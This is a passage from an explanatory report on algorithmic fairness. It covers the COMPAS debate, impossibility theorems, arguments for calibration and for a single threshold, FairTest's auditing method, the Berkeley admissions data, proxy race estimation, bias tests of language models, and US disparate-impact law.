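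| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

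Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. The company argued that a higher-risk score should mean the same thing for everyone. In ProPublica's own data it nearly does, with a precision of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The tool also ranks people about equally well within each group, putting pairs of white defendants in the right order 62.5% of the time and pairs of Black defendants 62.3% of the time. An earlier study by the company had found 69% and 67%.

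The two sides were arguing from the same records, and neither had its sums wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be right with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here PPV stands for positive predictive value, another name for precision, and FNR is the false negative rate. The identity is a piece of bookkeeping. Take the hiring example. The last term is the share of qualified people whom the program selects. The middle term is the number of unqualified people it selects for each qualified one. The first term converts the result from a share of the qualified into a share of the unqualified. For the equal-errors program it gives:

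- Group A: 500/500 × 50/400 × 0.8 = 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 10%
- Group B: 200/800 × 80/160 × 0.8 = 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%

If the employer wants group B to match group A's precision of 89% and false negative rate of 20%, group B's false positive rate must be 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 2.5%, a quarter of group A's. When base rates differ between groups, at least one of precision, the false negative rate and the false positive rate must differ too.

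As an exception, an imperfect program can satisfy all three requirements if it never selects an unqualified person and misses the same share of qualified people in each group. Its precision is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, but very few real systems avoid selecting unqualified people entirely.

The identity also implies that if COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for both groups, the difference in base rates would still have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the difference in base rates forced some imbalance but did not determine the size of the gap.

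Equal error rates would have led to a different complaint. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37%. If those rates had applied to both groups, about 67% of the Black defendants with higher-risk scores would have reoffended, compared with 56% of the white ones. A white defendant could then have objected that the same score overstated their risk of reoffending.

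According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset also included too many reoffenders, and correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The precision figures are therefore too high. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did. A more basic problem, which the correction does not fix, is that "reoffended" means "arrested again", and arrests can be a skewed label in the same way as healthcare costs.

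### The same conflict for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once someone has turned a score into a yes or a no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three requirements:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 really do have the property.
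- People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack it get the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a scoring system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If y is the average score of qualified people and x is the average score of unqualified people, then:

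p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives y − x = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0, which is perfect prediction.

The hiring example illustrates this conflict. Given its base rates, if qualified people score 0.8 on average in both groups, calibration requires unqualified people to average 0.20 in group A and 0.05 in group B, so the average score of unqualified people is four times as high in group A.

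The theorem applies to any method of producing scores, so a judge who estimates risks without software faces the same limits. Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which requirement to give up.

### Conflicting criteria and missing information

These proofs explain why one system can't satisfy every criterion, but they don't explain the photo tagger. Its developer could replace every "ape" label with "bicycle" without changing the accuracy or the frequency of "person", because those rates don't measure what the labels mean. The replacement would not conflict with fair selection or equal accuracy.

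| Criterion | What an analyst needs, besides group membership | Equal-errors program | Equal-selection program | Photo tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The decisions | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Equalized odds | The decisions and the truth | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| No demeaning content | The outputs and a judgement of their meaning | Nothing to judge | Nothing to judge | Fails |

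For the tagger, the table treats the label "person" as the decision.

The two reasons for using several criteria therefore call for different responses. Better records or more knowledgeable reviewers may be enough when information is missing, but when criteria conflict, someone has to decide which matters more, however good the records are.

In practice, people often choose a fairness criterion because they lack the information that other criteria require. Bargh and colleagues note that statistical parity is popular because an analyst can check it without knowing the truth about each individual. One of their examples is an investigation into whether students with government grants were eligible for them. They urge analysts to find out whether base rates differ before relying on parity. This is good advice but hard to follow, since an analyst who doesn't know the truth about individuals often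 doesn't know the base rates either.

### The case for a single threshold

Some researchers argue that most of the conflicting criteria in the proofs are poor measures of fairness, so it does not matter much that a system cannot satisfy them all. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike.

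For decisions about detaining defendants before trial, the cut-off can be derived from costs and benefits. Detaining someone is worthwhile if the person's risk of committing a crime, multiplied by the benefit of preventing it, exceeds the cost of detention. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. Under this rule, defendants with the same risk get the same decision regardless of race.

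A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates because the groups' risks are distributed differently. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. More Black defendants were therefore above any threshold, including some who would not have reoffended. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, however far from it they are, so it can differ between groups held to the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

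Equalising false positive rates in Broward County with the smallest overall loss would require detention thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel print these figures in reverse, but only this order fits their conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard. A white defendant with a 20% risk would be detained, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. If most violence happens within communities, Black residents would also suffer most of the additional crime.

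A lower false positive rate is not always an improvement. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made their predictions for Black defendants worse by giving groups of low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. When the false positive rates became equal, the model ranked a Black reoffender above a Black non-reoffender only 57% of the time, down from 76% and close to the 50% expected by chance. Such a model would detain many Black defendants because of chance rather than their risk of reoffending.

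Their other example concerns policing. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, so the false positive rate is 20%. The police then start arresting Black people for minor drug offences. This brings in another 500 low-risk defendants, all of whom the court releases. The false positive rate falls to 10%, although 500 more people have been arrested and nobody is better off.

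Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to college admissions in a later version of the paper. They prove that several popular criteria would usually leave a college with a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one it could otherwise have chosen. One criterion would force the college to admit every applicant with equal probability. College places are limited, and people disagree about how to weigh diversity against preparation. The researchers contrast this with diabetes screening, where there are enough tests for everyone and people largely agree on what a good policy would achieve.

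These arguments make a convincing case against treating any gap in error rates as proof of bias, but a weaker case for using a single threshold everywhere. A single threshold can be no fairer than the risk estimates it is applied to. The hospital tool that predicted costs applied the same cut-offs to everyone but underestimated how ill Black patients were. Using a single threshold also assumes that a mistake harms everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge both limits and accept that different thresholds may sometimes be justified. The approach has no obvious use for the photo tagger, because the label "ape" is equally insulting wherever the threshold is set.

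### The case for calibration

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends calibration with a thought experiment about coins. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

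| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm makes the best possible predictions and ignores which room people are in, so it does not seem unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet it violates statistical parity, equalized odds and equal precision, even though the base rates are the same, because Room B has more coins that are close to 50% and hard to predict. The algorithm satisfies only calibration among the 11 criteria Hedden considers, and Hedden concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness. Violating them may still be evidence that something is wrong.

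*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), which summarises a paper by Viganò and others, replies to Hedden's coin example by arguing that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden agrees that race differs from room membership, because race affects what happens to people and has been a basis of oppression. The example still proves that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real systems, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

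A calibrated score can also be blatantly discriminatory. In the hiring example, suppose the employer ignores all differences between members of group B and gives each a score of 0.2. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of them are qualified. If the employer then selects only people who score above 0.5, it rejects all 200 qualified members of the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, using the example of a bank that judges applicants only by their postcode. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

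Calibration can conflict with keeping protected attributes out of a system. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men, so the score overstated women's risk. Fixing this generally requires giving the tool each defendant's sex. According to ProPublica, the company behind COMPAS sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. When the two requirements conflict, Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership.

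For Hedden, reinforcing a harmful stereotype is a side effect of using an algorithm and does not make its predictions unfair. This position is consistent, but it deliberately excludes representational harm from the criterion. Testing the calibration of each of the tagger's labels would not capture that harm either, because the five wrong "ape" labels would count the same as the five wrong "bicycle" labels.

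### How far a compromise can go

The proofs are about exact equality, which few people need. Suppose the base rates in the hiring example were 50% for group A and 45% for group B, with the same error rates as before. The program's precision would be 89% for group A and 87% for group B. It would select 45% of group A and 41.5% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.92. An employer could reasonably regard this program as satisfying all the criteria.

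Better predictions also reduce the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, a program with a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 99% for group A and 96% for group B. But this is the same program whose impact ratio was 0.41, and greater accuracy makes it harder for an employer to achieve equal selection rates as well.

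Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a scoring system can meet all three of their requirements only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. It can come close only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. COMPAS met neither condition, because its base rates were 12 percentage points apart and its predictions were mediocre.

Another approach is to weaken one of the criteria. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a requirement called Spanning. Every calibrated system satisfies it, and it is also compatible with equalized odds in realistic cases. However, Spanning doesn't require a score to mean the same thing in every group, which may be acceptable for a bank that only needs to rank applicants but is awkward for a judge who has to interpret a particular score.

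### Formulas that cover everything

It is possible to write all three problems as one formula. Tramèr and colleagues do so with their broad definition of an unwarranted association, a link between group and output that no explanatory factor accounts for. The analyst has to choose the output and the explanatory factor, and those choices determine which criterion comes out:

| Output to test | Explanatory factor | Resulting criterion |
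|---|---|---|
| The decision | None | Statistical parity |
| The decision | Whether the person is qualified | Equalized odds |
| Whether the person is qualified | The score | Calibration |
| Whether the prediction is wrong | None | Equal overall error rates |

The third row stretches the definition a little, since the truth about a person is not an output of the system.

For the equal-errors program, the same formula applied to the same 2,000 people can show a strong association between group and selection or none, depending on the choice of explanatory factor. With no explanatory factor, the association is strong, with selection rates of 45% and 24%. If being qualified counts as an explanation, the association disappears, because the program selects 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups.

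Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that none of the statistical measures they reviewed suits every case. They advise choosing an output that reflects what users get from the system, such as the price in a shop or the error in a health prediction.

Under a strict reading of the definition, the photo tagger has no unwarranted association, even though it labeled five people "ape" and all five were in group B. If the output is whether the label is wrong, there is no association with group. If the output is the label "ape", the association must be statistically significant, but chance alone would put all five cases in the same group about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵), which is above the conventional 5% threshold.

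*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) uses a second unifying formula, from decision theory. It compares the average loss across groups, where the loss is a number assigned to each way a system can treat a person. If the loss is 1 for every selected person and 0 for everyone else, equal averages mean statistical parity. If the loss is 1 for every mistake and 0 otherwise, equal averages mean equal overall error rates.

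For equalized odds, Than proposes a loss of 1 for each qualified person who is rejected. The average loss under the printed formula is then the false negative rate multiplied by the base rate, not the false negative rate alone, as Than states. In the equal-errors program, this average is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%, in group A and 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%, in group B, although the false negative rate is 20% in both. To get the false negative rate, the analyst has to average over qualified people only, another choice that the general formula leaves open.

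The general form is still useful because a proof about an arbitrary loss covers many criteria at once. For example, Than proves that if every rule is wrong about one group at least 10% of the time, a rule with equal error rates must be wrong at least 10% of the time overall, even if near-perfect predictions are possible for everyone else. Unlike the earlier results, which show conflicts between definitions of fairness, this one shows a conflict between a single definition and accuracy.

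A loss function can also give insults more weight. If an analyst gives "bicycle" a loss of 1 and "ape" a loss of 100, the average loss is 0.005 per photograph in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the formula now reflects the problem. But the whole difference comes from the number 100, which the analyst had to choose based on what the word means.

Even if we measure the right quantity, making it equal across groups may be the wrong goal. The two groups would have the same average loss if the tagger labelled 500 of the 1,000 people in group A as bicycles and still labelled five people in group B as apes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which are about how one person fares relative to others, from non-comparative ones. A person labelled an ape has a non-comparative complaint, which would be just as strong if the tagger had never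 processed a photograph of anyone else.

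## How to detect each problem in a running system

Tramèr and colleagues built FairTest to help developers find unfairness in the records of a working system. It is a useful worked example because a single design covers all three problems.

### What FairTest needs and what it measures

The developer gives FairTest a table with a row for each user and four kinds of information:

- The output (O) is what the system did for the user, or something calculated from it, such as the size of a prediction error.
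- Protected attributes (S) are characteristics such as race, sex or income.
- Contextual attributes (X) are features that divide users into recognisable subgroups, such as state or occupation.
- Explanatory attributes (E) are the explanatory factors, such as the department in the Berkeley admissions.

FairTest then runs one of three investigations.

| Investigation | When a developer would use it | Main measure |
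|---|---|---|
| Testing | They suspect a particular gap, for example in prices | Difference or ratio of rates, or normalised mutual information |
| Error profiling | They have predictions and the right answers | Correlation between the size of the error and the protected attribute |
| Discovery | The system has too many possible outputs to list the suspicious ones | Logistic regression of group on labels |

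A difference or ratio works for two groups and two outcomes. For an attribute with more values, such as race, FairTest uses mutual information:

MI = Σ P(o, s) × ln[P(o, s) ÷ (P(o) × P(s))]

The sum covers every combination of an outcome o and a group s. If outcomes were independent of group, P(o, s) would equal P(o) × P(s), and every term would be zero. FairTest normalises the sum to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the outcome or the group, whichever is smaller.

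The normalised figure is hard to interpret, so FairTest also prints the counts. In the Staples simulation, poorer white Californians were 1.8 times as likely as richer ones to pay the high price, yet the normalised figure for this gap was only about 0.011.

Correlation is easier to interpret, but it only detects linear relationships. If a model makes large errors for both the youngest and the oldest patients, the correlation between age and error size could be near zero.

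For labels, FairTest predicts each person's group from the labels their photograph received:

P(S = 1) = logistic(β₀ + β₁b₁ + … + β_d b_d)

Each b is 1 if the photograph has that label and 0 if not, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. The coefficient β shows how strongly a label points to one group. A coefficient of 0.7 means the label doubles the odds. FairTest keeps the labels with the strongest links, 35 for each race in the image tagger experiment, and compares how often each group receives them.

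This method finds strong associations whether or not they are offensive, so a developer still has to read the list to judge which ones are. It is also poor at finding rare offensive labels. If the tagger had applied the label "gorilla" to only one person, the association would not have been statistically significant.

### Searching for the worst-affected subgroups

A gap may exist only in part of the population, but a search over all possible subgroups would always find one. For example, a subgroup of high-income women and low-income men would show a perfect link between sex and income. FairTest therefore considers only subgroups defined by contextual attributes, such as researchers aged 50 or under.

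There can still be far too many to check. In one test with 40 features, there were more than 200 million possible subgroups of at least 100 people. FairTest narrows the search with a decision tree:

1. It measures the association between the protected attribute and the output among all users.
2. It tries dividing the users by each contextual attribute in turn, and rejects any division that produces no subgroup with a stronger association.
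3. It keeps the division with the highest average association across the resulting subgroups.
4. It repeats the process inside each subgroup, and stops when no division raises the association, the subgroup is too small or its description is too long.

In American census data, 89% of women and 70% of men earned $50,000 or less, a gap of 19 percentage points. FairTest found a gap of 30 points among people with a higher education, where the figures were 76% for women and 46% for men. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no earlier fairness research that had reported this wider gap. FairTest's tree found gaps about as large as an unguided search did, while examining an eighth to a quarter as many candidates.

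Because the tree splits on one attribute at a time, it can miss some subgroups. Suppose a system favours men among young northerners and old southerners, and favours women by the same amount among young southerners and old northerners. If the four subgroups are equally large, dividing users by age alone or region alone shows no gap between men and women, so the search stops before it divides them by both.

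### Ruling out chance

A search for the largest gaps will find some that are due to chance. FairTest therefore finds subgroups in one part of the data and tests them in another. It also applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value a gap needs to count as significant. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.) With 100 subgroups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 100, the next below 0.05 ÷ 99, and so on. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

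In the Staples simulation, the tree proposed 224 subgroups, and 100 of them passed the corrected test. FairTest reported 21, because it leaves out any subgroup whose gap is no larger than the gap in a bigger group that contains it. It ranks the rest by the low end of the plausible range for each gap, so a large but very uncertain gap does not automatically come first.

A developer who finds a gap will want to investigate further, but their next question will depend on data they have already seen. FairTest therefore requires developers to state in advance how many investigations they plan and reserves separate test data for each, which leaves less data per test. When three investigations were planned instead of one, the Staples report listed 13 subgroups instead of 21, though the worst-affected subgroup stayed the same.

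To test whether this approach works, Tramèr and colleagues created 988,871 synthetic users and a program that gave each a random yes or no. They planted ten disparities in subgroups defined by location and race. In one subgroup, for instance, 60% of richer people and 40% of poorer people might get a yes. They varied the sizes of the subgroups and of the disparities, and averaged the results over ten trials.

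In a benchmark where researchers had planted disparities, FairTest reported no false ones. It reliably found strong disparities affecting a few hundred people, and effects as small as 2.5% in larger groups, but often missed small effects in small groups. Such effects are hard to distinguish from chance. In a subgroup of 100 richer and 100 poorer people who each have a 50% chance of a yes, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 7 percentage points, so a real gap of 5 points would be hard to notice. A clean report is therefore weak evidence that a system treats a small minority fairly. The benchmark was also favourable to FairTest, because attributes in the data could describe every affected subgroup.

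Some later methods don't account for this limit. In mFARM, the test of medical language models, Adappanavar and colleagues give a model a perfect score on a measure if they find no statistically significant difference between groups. A model can therefore look fairer because the test included fewer patients.

### How departments explained the Berkeley gap

Controlling for an explanatory attribute can make a gap disappear, as in the Berkeley admissions records. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study in 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that the university would have admitted 277 more women at equal rates.

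They then looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could analyse, only four had a significant gap against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had a significant gap against men, with a shortfall of 64 men. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Share of the 2,691 men who applied there | Share of the 1,835 women who applied there | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
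|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 45% | 30% |

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which were the easiest to get into, but only 7% of the women did. If both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, the admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, according to Freedman and colleagues. The women's figure is uncertain because a third of its weight comes from departments A and B, which had only 133 female applicants.

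Bickel and colleagues did a similar calculation for the whole university. Given where women applied, they expected 1,433 to get in, and 1,493 did.

They also warn that when many departments are tested, one may show a large gap by chance. The department with the strongest bias against women had a gap that chance would produce only 69 times in 100,000, but with 85 departments, the probability that at least one would have so large a gap by chance is 5.7%. Their other warning is that opposite biases can cancel out in the total, as in the warehouse and finance example, so FairTest also reports each department separately.

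### When the explanation is itself unfair

Discrimination could have shaped women's choice of department, as Bickel and colleagues partly acknowledge. They write that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" towards more crowded fields, often because schools had not prepared them in mathematics. Departments could also have discouraged women from applying. A department known for treating women badly might get few female applicants yet admit them at the same rate as men.

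The records don't include qualifications either. If only exceptionally strong women applied to department A, they might have deserved an admission rate higher than 82%. Bickel and colleagues assumed that male and female applicants to a department were equally qualified, because testing this was impractical.

The objection is serious. In the earlier lending example, if an analyst accepts district as an explanatory factor, the whole gap of 20 percentage points between white and Black applicants disappears, by the same arithmetic as at Berkeley.

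FairTest only reports associations, and Tramèr and colleagues leave developers to judge them under company policy. But a company has an interest in accepting its own explanations, and FairTest also depends on developers being honest. A partial safeguard is to publish the gap with and without the explanatory factor, along with the reason for accepting that factor.

It also helps to ask who controls the factor. Berkeley's admissions committees did not choose where people applied, so comparing applicants within departments is a fair test of the committees, though it does not show that women had an equal chance of graduate study. The lender, however, chose to use district and has to justify using it.

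### When nobody recorded race or sex

Many companies have no record of which group each user belongs to. American lenders, for example, generally may not collect an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages. Auditors often guess it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, but a white person is twice as likely as a Black person to live in a certain area. For someone with that surname who lives there, the odds of being Black rather than white are 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 2, so the probability that the person is Black falls from 60% to 43%.

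In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance price for their postcode, age and sex. When the method classified someone as Black, it was right 74% of the time. But it classified only 65% of Black voters as Black, and 32% as white.

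| How the analyst determines race | Extra monthly premium for Black voters, compared with white voters |
|---|---|
| Voters' own reports | $2.66 |
| Guesses, counting only the effect of mixing up groups | $1.71 |
| Guesses, as an auditor would use them | $3.42 |

Misclassifying people's race shrinks the measured gap in average premiums. The group labeled Black includes many white people, which lowers its average, and the group labeled white includes 140,072 Black people, which raises its average.

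A second error more than offsets this. The guesses depend partly on address, and so do insurance prices. The method probably recognises Black people more often in mostly Black areas, and if insurance costs more there, the gap measured with guessed race will be too large. Even after adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with guessed race.

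Guessing can make a gap look larger or smaller, so a single figure is misleading. Xin and colleagues cite earlier work that instead calculates the range of disparities consistent with the available data.

Auditors sometimes have group data for only some people. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that choose between five ways of building or adjusting a model. Hiding race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%, partly because each rerun drew a different sample. Tomar proposes that auditors report, as a baseline, how often rerunning with complete labels changes the recommendation.

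Tomar hid the labels only while building and applying the models, then measured fairness with the complete labels, which a real auditor could not do. The result therefore doesn't show that missing labels are harmless.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it cannot calculate its error rates directly. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes training a model to predict the missing outcomes, but the model's predictions may be wrong in the same direction as the original decisions.

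Evaluating a system only on known outcomes can make it look better than it is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of people who were denied bail but would not have reoffended. The paper is part of a line of research that addresses this problem with statistical inference, including methods that calculate upper and lower limits for a system's performance.

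An invented bank shows how such limits work. It has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 540 |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 60 |
| Rejected | 200 | 400 |
| False negative rate, with no assumptions | 0% to 22% | 0% to 43% |
| False negative rate, if 50% to 90% of rejected applicants would have repaid | 12% to 20% | 27% to 40% |

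Among approved applicants, 90% of each group repaid, so the groups look identical. The false negative rate could be higher for either group, depending on what we assume about the rejected applicants. Under the assumption in the last row, it must be higher for group B. The bank could test that assumption, on which the conclusion depends, by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally reject, though some of them would default.

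People who never apply are even harder to account for. A lender that advertises only in white neighbourhoods might treat all its applicants fairly and still exclude most Black borrowers. An auditor could not see this in the lender's decision records and would have to compare the applicants with the people who could have applied.

### Testing language models

FairTest's label search assumes a fixed list of labels, but a language model produces free-form text. Current methods usually use a second language model to turn that text into something an analyst can count.

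In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025), Pan, Raj and Zhu had three models write short stories about characters of different sexes, races and religions. In their main design, they collected more than 29,000 stories for each model and type of prompt. Another model extracted descriptions of each character, and the researchers tested which descriptions appeared unusually often for a particular group. This method resembles FairTest's label search, but nobody has to supply the labels. The links they found included "struggles to communicate" for Asian characters and "successful entrepreneur" for Black characters.

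This method is better for finding possible bias than for proving it. A description qualifies if its p-value is below 0.05, and this threshold alone would let through about one in 20 descriptions with no real link to a group. The distinctiveness score also compares each group with whichever other group has the fewest mentions of the description. If a description appears 50, 49, 48 and 10 times for four equally sized groups, it counts as distinctive for the first three.

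Prompt wording matters too. Stories about two characters were nearly always positive, so Pan and colleagues also prompted for conflict and disappointment.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes assumptions that are easier to see in answers to users' questions, such as when a model suggests an interpreter to Asian or Hispanic people or adds religious dietary rules that the user did not ask for. The researchers built their categories by repeatedly reading the models' answers, so this approach also depends on people recognising a problem.

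When a language model makes yes-or-no decisions, a more rigorous search is possible. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without.
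3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision changes, and test whether it changes more often in one direction.

If 60 applications succeed only with the feature and 30 succeed only without it, z is (60 − 30) ÷ √(60 + 30), or about 3.2. The p-value is about 0.002, which would be convincing if the researchers had tested only one feature. But if they had tested 50, they would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 50, or 0.001, so this result would not be statistically significant.

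The search found effects that nobody had specified in advance, such as preferences related to Spanish fluency and formal writing. In hiring, several models favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for hidden influences, so they discarded any feature that a model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions. An auditor looking for discrimination should keep those features, because a model that openly rejects people for their religion is still discriminating.

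A more basic limitation of paired applications is that they can't show whether an applicant's school, address or work history acts as a proxy for race, because changing the name leaves those details the same. Tramèr and colleagues similarly note that an experiment with made-up rich and poor customers would not have revealed the problem with Staples' prices unless the customers also lived in realistic places. To detect proxies, an auditor needs the system's decisions about real applicants.

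## Which of the three problems the law reaches

Laws against discrimination mostly cover decisions, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. They therefore apply much better to disparate impact than to unequal errors or offensive labels. But US federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases, and enforcement now depends mainly on private lawsuits and the states.

### Discrimination by intent and by effect

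American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published in September 2026 by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives a policy that women cannot be police officers as an example of disparate treatment.

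JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces disparate-impact claims to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In the state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had started before the requirement were doing the same jobs well without diplomas. Nobody had proved that the company meant to exclude Black workers, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because it could not show that the diploma was related to the work.

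A later ruling made such cases harder to win, so in 1991 Congress wrote the test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work. Suppose an employer screens applicants with a computer game that selects 60% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants. A case would go through three steps:

1. The rejected applicants show that the game causes the disparity. They have to identify the practice responsible, so a gap in the employer's overall hiring is not usually enough.
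2. The employer has to show that the game is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Evidence that high scorers do the job better would help.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. This might be a sample of the actual work that predicts performance equally well and selects 58% and 52%.

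An employer that finds such a gap can't close it by choosing applicants by race. If it had selected 22 of its 50 Black applicants, choosing eight more because they are Black would match the white selection rate, but it would be disparate treatment. The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, but the court held that fear alone did not justify a decision based on race.

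### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Its main argument is that businesses can protect themselves from claims under those rules only by considering race and racially balancing their results.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new rule was published on April 22, 2026 and has been in force since July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it is a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming a group.

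Suppose a model learns by itself to favour districts with few defaults, as in the earlier lending example. If nobody intended the resulting racial gap, the lender does not violate the new federal rule.

The CFPB relies mainly on the credit law's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that act refers to the effects of an action as well as the motive. The credit law has no similar wording about effects. But the old regulation relied on the credit law's legislative history, in which Congress had referred to the *Griggs* test, and some courts had accepted disparate-impact claims about credit. The agency's reading is plausible, but the question is less settled than its rule suggests.

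The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's hiring guidelines are unconstitutional because they create liability without considering an employer's likely intent. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes three changes that the office wants:

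- An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose.
- Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that outside factors did not.
- Any alternative would have to be equally effective for the employer.

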